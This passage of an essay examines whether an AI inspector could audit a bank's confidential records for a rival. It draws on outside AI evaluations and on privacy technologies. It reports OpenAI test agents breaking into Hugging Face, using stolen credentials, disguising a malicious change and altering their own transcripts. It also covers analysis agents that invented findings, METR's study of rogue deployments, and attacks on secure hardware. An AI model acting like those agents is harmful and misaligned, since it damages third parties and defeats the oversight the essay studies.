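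A lawyer can now describe in a paragraph what counts as relevant, and a language model applies that description to each document and gives a reason. The *Broiler Chicken* test works just as well on this kind of review because it checks only the results. A single accuracy figure for language models would be of little use to the banks. Results depend on the instructions, the documents and how much people agree about the right answer, so a model that does well on price-fixing emails would need a new test on loan files.

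### Six days at OpenAI

A much harder test of AI's ability to read internal records came in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

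For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had seven agreed questions to answer, including what the agents had done, why, and whether they had tried to conceal it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

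Most of the transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so three people could not read them all in the time available. They gave most of the reading to "analysis agents" running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free model credits, and the team estimates it used about $400,000 worth.

That comes to roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reading 100,000 loan files would cost Bank B about $30 million a year, more than Bank A would save by cheating. A real inspection should be much cheaper, because loan files are far shorter than these transcripts and the $400,000 also paid for repeated passes over the same material. But an inspector that has to work out how each decision was made will cost far more to run than one that only sorts messages by topic.

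### The first records covered less than a third of the activity

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the team asked for broader data. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The full set of messages arrived late on the last day. On 3 August, the team proposed a wider set of data but offered to carry on without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI took that option, saying that assembling everything would take substantially longer.

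On their second visit, the researchers tested how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each came from. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the agent found the source transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

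OpenAI then invited the team back a third time and gave it all 1,196 transcripts from the relevant tests and dates that referred to the message board. This time the analysis agent traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and Wijk and colleagues believe it identified the writers of six more. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimate that their data included a bit over 90 per cent of the message-board activity.

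The team learned only from the larger set that agents had altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. As far as it could find, all the alterations were small tests. "Our view of the incident changed in big ways," Cotra said in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. Had the investigation ended after the two days originally planned, the researchers would have written a less complete report from records that OpenAI had chosen. They did warn in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and Forethought wants this kind of warning in the second half of an inspector's verdict.

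This check can reveal missing records that an elusion test can't, because lawyers draw an elusion sample only from documents that the company has collected. The researchers at OpenAI used one set of records to test whether another was complete. An inspector at Bank A could similarly pick 100 loans at random from the bank's payment records and look for the file, the approval and the messages behind each one. If it found them for only 30 loans, it would know that it had seen a small part of the evidence, even if everything it had seen looked innocent. Refused applications would need a separate list, since they don't appear in payment records.

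The tracing was far from perfect. When OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the writers of the original 15 messages, it found six in the transcripts, but the analysis agent had found only three of them. Six is a very small sample, but an inspector with the same weakness might wrongly tell Bank B that Bank A had withheld records, when the inspector had failed to find them.

### Good with clocks, poor with motives

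The AI tools did better on some tasks than others. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so an analysis agent wrote a script to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. Wijk and colleagues tested the estimates on about 139,000 actions whose times they knew. Half were within about 12 seconds of the correct time, and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes. The few large errors, the largest about nine hours, came where no known times were nearby.

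An estimate that is typically off by 12 seconds is not enough to accuse Bank A of approving a loan in four seconds. The researchers could at least state how accurate the time estimates were, because they had a correct answer to compare each one with. They had no such accuracy figures for most of what the analysis agents told them about the agents' behaviour.

Some of the mistakes the team caught were basic. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The team also ran 12 sweeps in which GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript, looking for one kind of behaviour in each sweep. A sweep for altered entries found clear evidence of them in 96 transcripts, but missed several cases the team knew about from other work. An earlier sweep for deception had not picked up any altered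 entries.

Results also depended on the definition. One classifier's estimate was that 20 per cent or more of agents had a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Earlier estimates for the same incident were around 50 per cent, using looser criteria that also included some related behaviour. Both figures could be correct. Bank A's verdict could vary just as much if the contract did not define hidden delegation.

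The most worrying errors for an inspector are errors of judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the plan and the project's owner might have too. Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the New York Times that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous", The Indian Express reports.

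A bank's files contain many explanations in which staff justify their own actions. A branch manager might write that officers "rely on their experience to confirm the model's view", and a credulous inspector could report this as human review. The approval times and unopened accounts might contradict this, but the inspector would have to give them more weight than the manager's fluent explanation.

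GPT-5.6 Sol was partly reading about its own conduct, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no cases in which it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have caught it. They also think that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But the investigation would have been infeasible in six days without AI.

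The AI's work was difficult to check because the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, many of them hard to follow. For several of the 12 sweeps, the team had no time to read much of the analysis. Unlike Bank B, the three researchers could still open a transcript when a claim looked odd.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI decided what the investigators could look at. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' earlier activity in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the causes of the behaviour, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

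OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The team had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in its private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. The team also discloses that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

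Some of the sharpest criticism came from a colleague, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. He told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that outside assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

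Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September that the company might have limited the audit, and that the operation seemed broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. The letter mentioned nearly 20,000 posts that researchers had since discovered. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had answered questions about the incidents without releasing the logs the office had requested. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own account, published the same day as the researchers' report, left out the specific prompt it had given the agents.

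OpenAI says that it invited the researchers in, supported publication and will use what it learned to improve later investigations. It had no obligation to do so, and it kept adding data when the researchers showed that they needed it. This is some evidence of good faith, but it also means that the quality of the investigation depended on the goodwill of the company under investigation. Two rival banks couldn't count on that goodwill, so their contract would need to include a right to more data.

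The argument continued in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced further work by METR and three other groups. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI would choose which staff Apollo Research, one of the groups, could speak to, and that OpenAI could withhold information from Apollo to protect OpenAI's intellectual property. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise, but was glad that it was happening at all and with credible partners.

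### Finding a message and knowing who decided

An inspector that finds every relevant record must still interpret what it finds. Suppose an officer at Bank A writes to a colleague, "Went with the model on this one." Any decent search would find the message, and any lawyer would call it relevant, but it doesn't show whether the officer studied the file first or never opened it.

Researchers have measured how well document searches work in litigation for decades because someone can supply the right answer. In the TREC exercise, a senior lawyer ruled on disputed documents. Nobody can rule with the same authority on who made the decision in an old loan file, because the loan officer may not remember or may have reasons not to be fully truthful.

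The banks could get around this by creating cases with known answers. They might have officers process several hundred test loans, reading the whole file without AI for some and accepting the AI's recommendation without reading the file for others. The inspector would then sort the loans into the two groups using only the records, which would give the banks a detection rate and a false alarm rate for individual loans. The test would probably overstate the inspector's accuracy, because staff told to accept the recommendation are likely to leave plainer traces than staff who slip into the habit over a busy year and write a sentence of reasons each time.

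In a lawsuit, the opponent also eventually sees the documents, a protection that confidential inspection gives up. Peck noted in *Rio Tinto* that a party can check a search by looking for gaps in what it receives, as well as by looking at estimates of recall. If a reply turns up without the email it answers, the other side can ask for that email. It can also question the senders under oath and argue for its own interpretation before a judge. Recall of 75 per cent is tolerable partly because a motivated opponent will scrutinize the documents that the search did find.

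Bank B would not have any of this. If the inspector took "Went with the model on this one" as a sign of careful agreement, it would return a verdict of "compliant", and nobody at Bank B would know that the officer had written that remark.

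## Which people and bodies already read rivals' secrets and report only conclusions?

Bank B would have to accept a conclusion about files it can't open. Companies already do this in mergers, lawsuits and antitrust settlements. They rely on a trusted intermediary, a person or body allowed to see a party's secrets on condition that it reports only agreed conclusions. So far these intermediaries have been people. The fear of losing money or a career does much to keep them honest, but it might not work on an AI.

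### Clean teams

Suppose Bank A wants to buy Bank B. To decide how much to offer, Bank A needs to know what Bank B charges its customers and how many of its loans are going bad. But the banks remain competitors until the deal closes, and if it falls through, Bank A will still know its rival's prices. American and European antitrust law therefore limits what they can tell each other before closing.

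Merging companies usually set up a clean team to handle each other's secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines clean teams as people who can see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Most members are outside lawyers, accountants and consultants. Employees can join if they have no part in pricing or sales, and they may have to promise to stay out of such jobs for some months if the deal collapses.

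The team reads individual contracts and prices, and managers receive only totals, such as the $40 million a year that the merged bank would save on administration. Antitrust lawyers normally check the report before managers see it. For surveys of prices and costs in health care, the US antitrust agencies long offered a rule of thumb that the data should be more than three months old and come from at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of any figure. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, and it could not have helped two banks anyway, because each can work out the other's figure from their average. If Bank A charges a margin of 2.0 per cent and learns that the average is 2.2, it knows that Bank B charges 2.4.

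The European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million in 2018 over its purchase of PT Portugal. Before the Commission cleared the deal, Altice had given PT Portugal instructions about a marketing campaign and obtained detailed commercial information from it outside any confidentiality agreement. EU courts later reduced the fine slightly. The fine was for taking control too early, and the information was part of the evidence for that, so the case doesn't show how large a fine a leak alone would bring.

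A clean team member who passes on a price can expose their employer to a large fine, and a consultant who did so would struggle to find new clients. The restriction on later jobs is also needed because even an honest person can't unlearn a price. An AI inspector might avoid this problem. If its operator deletes its working memory after each job and never trains the model on Bank A's files, it has nothing to take to its next job. Bank A would still need proof that the operator had met both conditions.

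### Lawyers who can't tell their clients

In a lawsuit between competitors, an American judge can issue a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers read certain documents, often labeled "attorneys' eyes only". An outside lawyer can then study a rival's product plans and advise a client to settle without telling the client what the plans are.

It is harder to decide whether a company's own lawyers should see a rival's secrets, since some of them also advise on prices. In *U.S. Steel v United States* (1984), a federal appeals court held that a judge can't deny them access merely because they are employees. The judge has to consider whether the particular lawyer is involved in "competitive decisionmaking", which means advising on or taking part in decisions, such as pricing and product design, that the client makes using similar information about a competitor.

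*In re Deutsche Bank* (2010) extended this to lawyers who argue a patent case and also write patent applications for the same client. Such a lawyer could read a rival's secret plans and then draft a new patent to cover them. The same appeals court wanted judges to look at what each lawyer does, because a lawyer who shapes the content of applications is a bigger risk than one who only handles the paperwork. The side asking for a ban must also show that the ban's length and scope fit the risk.

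The banks could apply the same test to an AI inspector. A model with no memory of earlier jobs might pass easily, but the company behind it might not. If that company also sold Bank B its loan-pricing software, Bank A could reasonably object, as it could to a lawyer who sat in on Bank B's pricing meetings.

Lawyers sometimes break these orders by accident. In *Apple v Samsung*, Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, put an expert's report where Samsung staff could open it, without blacking out all the confidential terms of Apple's patent licences. In 2014 the judge ordered the firm to pay more than $2 million in costs to Apple and Nokia, whose licence terms were among those exposed. Lawyers who break an order deliberately also risk contempt of court and the loss of their licence. A judge could fine the company that runs an AI inspector, though not jail the AI itself. The threat of a fine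 would give the company a reason to test the inspector carefully, but would do little about errors the company hadn't noticed.

A judge can also appoint a special master, a neutral outsider who does part of the court's work. In 2018 the FBI searched the office of Michael Cohen, then Donald Trump's personal lawyer, and the court appointed Barbara Jones, a former federal judge, to go through the seized files. She reported which ones were legally privileged, so that prosecutors received only the rest. The parties don't have to rely on a special master's concern for their reputation, because they can object to a finding, and the judge can open the disputed file and decide afresh. An AI inspector's findings could go to a judge or arbitrator in the same way, if the banks agreed on one and kept the files long enough.

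### Technical committees

The standing body most like the banks' inspector was a technical committee of three software experts, created by the 2002 final judgment in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. The government chose one expert, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid all the committee's costs, including those of its office at the company's headquarters. The committee could read Microsoft's source code and interview its staff, and it reported to the government on whether the company was complying with the judgment.

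Unless both sides agreed otherwise, members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before they joined, or work for either in the two years after they left. These cooling-off periods guard against leaks and discourage inspectors from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there. With an AI inspector, the supplier could have a similar conflict of interest if it wants Bank A as a customer, so the banks might have to bar it from other business with either of them for a few years.

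Nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court, and its members could not testify. If they reported a violation, the government had to prove it with evidence it gathered itself. Two banks could adopt a similar rule. A verdict of "not compliant" would entitle Bank B to a fuller investigation by people but would not itself trigger a penalty, so a false alarm would do Bank A less harm.

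Judge Amit Mehta ordered a technical committee for Google in 2025, after ruling that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its experts can see source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement, and they help carry out an order requiring Google to share some of its search data with competitors. Their cooling-off periods are shorter, at six months before their service and a year after it. Both committees have the backing of a judge who can order the company to hand over a document. Bank A and Bank B would have only their contract, so they would need to name an arbitrator with similar powers.

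### One evaluator, four rival AI companies

The nearest precedent among AI companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which did not involve a court. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to a wide range of non-public information, such as how they used and monitored AI internally. METR therefore held the secrets of four direct competitors at once, whereas its investigation with Redwood at OpenAI later that year concerned one company.

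METR asked whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which of their non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote a public report that did not need their approval. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

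METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw without public notice before approving its information for publication, and that it disclosed redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also writes that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

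Readers will therefore stop believing METR if it goes easy on companies, and companies may stop inviting it if it doesn't. With an AI inspector, only the party renting it out has a stake in being invited back. The banks could fix the term in advance, say at five years, with neither allowed to cancel after a bad verdict. They could also require a bank to announce that it is leaving, though with only two parties Bank B would soon notice if Bank A left.

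### A conclusion without most of its evidence

A later case came closer to reporting only a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data over about 11 weeks, and they also interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI itself.

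METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This resembles the two-part verdict in Forethought's sketch, a conclusion followed by an account of its limits.

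Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement mildly supports those conclusions, because a company that had just called for a slowdown had little to gain from agreeing that it was speeding up.

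METR disagreed with Anthropic on some points even though Anthropic had given it access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared the public document with the private version. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

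METR could be honest and still misjudge the evidence, though. It notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together. Contempt, fines and cooling-off periods deter lying and leaking but don't improve anyone's judgement, and an outsider who can't see the evidence can't tell a careful reading from a poor one.

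### What more access would buy

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for audits of AI companies' safety and security practices, but any large organisation could grant most of the access listed. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the organisation | What it can't detect | Rough cost |
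|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Written statements and interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Records of management decisions; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Continuous access to internal communications about safety and security; authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or collusion between several parties; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
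| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, several independent audit teams and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-3 is the lowest level at which auditors continuously read internal communications. The banks would need at least that, because hidden delegation is a form of concealment and audits at the two lower levels can easily miss it. An AAL-3 audit at several million dollars a year might be affordable when delegation costs the other bank $30 million. However, Brundage and colleagues write that a party who expects the audited company to exploit any opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and a rival bank could well be that sceptical.

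They designed AAL-4 for such cases, including checks on an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

Their safeguards for auditors get stricter as access gets deeper. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Withdrawing it from an AI model would be harsher than striking off one accountant, because every copy would lose it at once and every earlier verdict from that model would come into doubt.

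AAL-3 also assumes that at least one of several auditors is honest and competent. Copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes, so the banks would need models from different developers, or people working alongside the AI.

Bank A's internal auditors would be a cheaper choice, and they already report to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that in-house auditors expose less sensitive information than outside firms but may raise more doubts about independence. Bank B would be unlikely to accept a clean verdict from Bank A's employees, but it might let them collect the records for an outside inspector.

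### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". But unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

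Under terms announced on 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings. METR may publicly criticise the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

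Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. The first evaluator it named was Faculty, part of Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, although a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

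Both companies also feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. Ideas raised in the negotiations included having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once. At Anthropic, the METR team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who deal with the company on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. An AI inspector that served both banks would need the same separation. Each bank could have its own copy, with no shared memory or communication between the copies, which would be easier to enforce than silence between colleagues.

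Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks though, according to Clubic, Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that an American bank examiner who reveals a borrower's name without permission can go to prison for up to a year. Bank examiners also have a legal right to be there, whereas METR is there by invitation.

OpenAI's four pilots, announced in November, are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one in detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

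The contract also gives Transluce some leverage. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted findings. Giving the full findings to board members might suit the banks too. Bank B would get the short verdict, while Bank A's independent directors would get the evidence behind it and be accountable if they ignored it.

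Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to others and that this kind of work has no standards yet. The banks' inspector would have to start with the kind of internal messages that these assessors can't read.

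Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, a loan officer at Bank A who wanted to tell the inspector about a branch that approves everything would first think about the risk to her job. An AI can't protect her from dismissal, so the banks would have to write that protection into their contract.

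## How could an inspector read everything and reveal only a verdict?

The lawyers, clean teams and evaluators who report on companies' secrets must learn those secrets themselves. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the recursive oversight problem, in which whoever oversees sensitive information could also misuse it. They also point out that anyone who receives a copy of some information can pass it on, and that it's often hard to share one fact without sharing others. A driver's licence shows a barman the customer's address as well as their date of birth, but a date of birth cut out of the licence would prove nothing. Similarly, a log entry showing that an officer approved a loan means little without the loan file, which also shows the price.

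A bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside. Trask and colleagues give the dog as an example of structured transparency. They divide structured transparency into five parts and explain them by comparison with sending a letter.

| Part | In a letter | For Bank A's records |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | Whoever runs the inspector can't read the files |
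| Output privacy | Leaving private details out of the text | Bank B can't work back from the verdict to prices or customers |
| Input verification | The signature | The files really are Bank A's records |
| Output verification | The wax seal | The agreed inspector read those files and produced this verdict |
| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither bank can change the questions or the rules alone |

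Researchers have tools for most of these. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, though even simple tasks need heavy computation. Output verification normally requires an auditor to look at the data, but cryptographic methods can show that an agreed test ran correctly and reveal only its result. Flow governance can require both banks to approve an inspection before it starts. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes a project by Twitter, Microsoft and three governments that planned to use software of this kind to let outside researchers audit the two companies' recommendation systems.

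Input verification is the hardest part for Bank A. Outsiders supply some of the documents in a loan file and can sign them digitally. If an accountant signs a borrower's accounts, any later change by Bank A invalidates the signature. But the messages and approval logs that show who decided a loan come from Bank A itself, and its signature would prove only that the bank supplied them, not that they are true. Bluemke and colleagues call a version of this the edit problem, in which the recipient can't tell whether the holder of some information changed it before sending it.

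Cryptographic commitments can reduce the problem. Each night, Bank A could run the day's records and a secret random number through a function that produces a short string, and send the string to Bank B. The string reveals nothing about the records, but changing one word in them would produce a different string. When the inspector reads the records months later, it can recompute the string and check that it matches the one Bank B received.

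*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses commitments like this in a scheme for checking what states compute in their data centres. Hardware that both sides have inspected would generate the strings automatically. Commitments work less well in an office, where people write the records. A commitment shows that nobody altered the records after that night, but if an officer typed a false reason that afternoon, the bank will have committed to the false reason.

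### An agreed model with agreed limits

Even with genuine records, someone or something has to interpret them. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving this job to an AI model inside what they call a trusted capable model environment. Several parties hold private data x₁, …, xₙ and want the answer to an agreed question,

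y = F(x₁, …, xₙ)

without learning anything else about each other's data. They agree beforehand on four things:

- the model
- the prompt
- what may go in
- what may come out.

In the simplest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Each enters a whole number, and the model may answer only "first" or "second". In another example, closer to the banks' problem, a regulator wants to know whether a firm stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the firm's code and database under a prompt that both sides have approved, and may answer only "YES" or "NO". For the banks, the prompt would contain their definition of a human decision, the input would be the records listed in the contract, and the output would be one of three verdicts.

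The model must also keep nothing from one job to the next. Information must flow only along routes the parties fixed in advance and can verify, and the model must be trustworthy and good at the task. Shumailov and colleagues write that all of this is only partly achievable today.

One proposal is to enforce the output limit in a separate protected environment. Bank A's inspector might write 50 pages of reasoning, but a short ordinary program would let through only "compliant", "not compliant" or "unable to tell". Even if someone had hidden a backdoor in the model, the verdict could carry no more information than a choice between those three answers.

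Cryptographers have ways to do without a trusted third party. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose two companies want to know how many of five age groups they both target. Each company writes a 1 for every group it targets and a 0 for every other group, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The calculation multiplies the two companies' digits for each group and adds up the results. One company encrypts every step, and the other works through the encrypted steps without seeing the values. A zero-knowledge proof, like the one proposed for the employee's medical records, lets one party prove a claim about its data without revealing the data.

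| | Multi-party computation | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted capable model environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to | Joint calculations on several parties' data | Proving a claim about one party's data | Tasks that are hard to define precisely |
| Relies on | Mathematical assumptions, parties not colluding, or both | A proof system that rejects false claims and reveals nothing else | A capable and trustworthy model |
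| Computing cost depends on | The size of the calculation | The size of the calculation | The cost of running the model |

Both cryptographic methods need a precisely defined calculation. They could handle "did at least ten minutes pass between opening the file and approving it?" but not "does this email suggest that the officer had read the accounts?", unless the calculation included the whole language model. That is possible in principle, but Gloria Z notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that using zero-knowledge proofs to show which model produced an output slows the model by several orders of magnitude. Harack and colleagues also consider these proofs impractical at scale.

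A model's guarantees are, as Shumailov and colleagues admit, "more heuristic and thus weaker" than those of cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure if certain mathematical problems are hard, but nobody can similarly prove that a model has correctly followed an instruction in ordinary language, because the instruction may not have one exact meaning. The parties still have to trust a third party, but they rely on its design and limits instead of a person's honesty.

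The paper also reports a discouraging test of Gemini-1.5-Flash, a Google model from 2024. The researchers generated a thousand random graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them, and coloured the points with three colours. They asked the model whether each colouring was correct, meaning that no line joined two points of the same colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time. Of the colourings it called correct, 83 per cent were, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the correct ones.

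Newer models would probably do much better. Still, the researchers noticed that models wrote correct code for the check more often than they did the check correctly themselves. The banks' inspector could use ordinary programs for timestamps and counts, and use the language model only for emails and written reasons.

### What secure hardware adds

Bank A still needs to know that the operator isn't reading its mail, and Bank B needs to know that the agreed model is the one running. Trusted execution environments can help with both. Following Gloria Z's account of the technology, an inspection might start like this:

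1. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that no software on the machine can read.
2. As the machine starts, it records a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. It signs a report of the fingerprint with a key that traces back to a secret built into the chip. The manufacturer certifies that the key is genuine.
4. Each bank checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to.
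5. Only then does Bank A send the key that unlocks its records.

Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use such hardware in production AI services to keep users' data private from the companies themselves.

However, the signed report, or attestation, identifies the software but doesn't show that the software does what it should. If the inspector sent difficult emails to a model on another company's server, they would leave the protected hardware, but the attestation would still be valid. The fingerprint can also miss something important, such as a setting that changes how the program behaves. Gloria Z considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail. An attestation also doesn't show what else the owner is running on the same machine.

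The hardware is also weaker against someone who can physically reach it. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected memory using a device attached to the machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the predictable way current processors encrypt memory, and a fix would require changes to the processor. The title of the Battering RAM paper, which is listed in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one version of the technology, describes the attack as low-cost, so Bank A could afford to try it with $20 million a year at stake.

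The machine's location therefore matters. Bank A might extract a signing key and forge a clean verdict if the machine were in its building, and Bank B might extract the loan files if it were in theirs. The banks would do better to rent a machine from a cloud company they both trust. *TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker has to install the device directly on the machine, which is harder to do in a tightly guarded data centre.

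Harack and colleagues propose a stricter version for rival states. The states would build a data centre on neutral territory, inspect and guard it together, and perhaps each keep the right to wipe its memory. Harack and colleagues believe construction could start immediately, but they write that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

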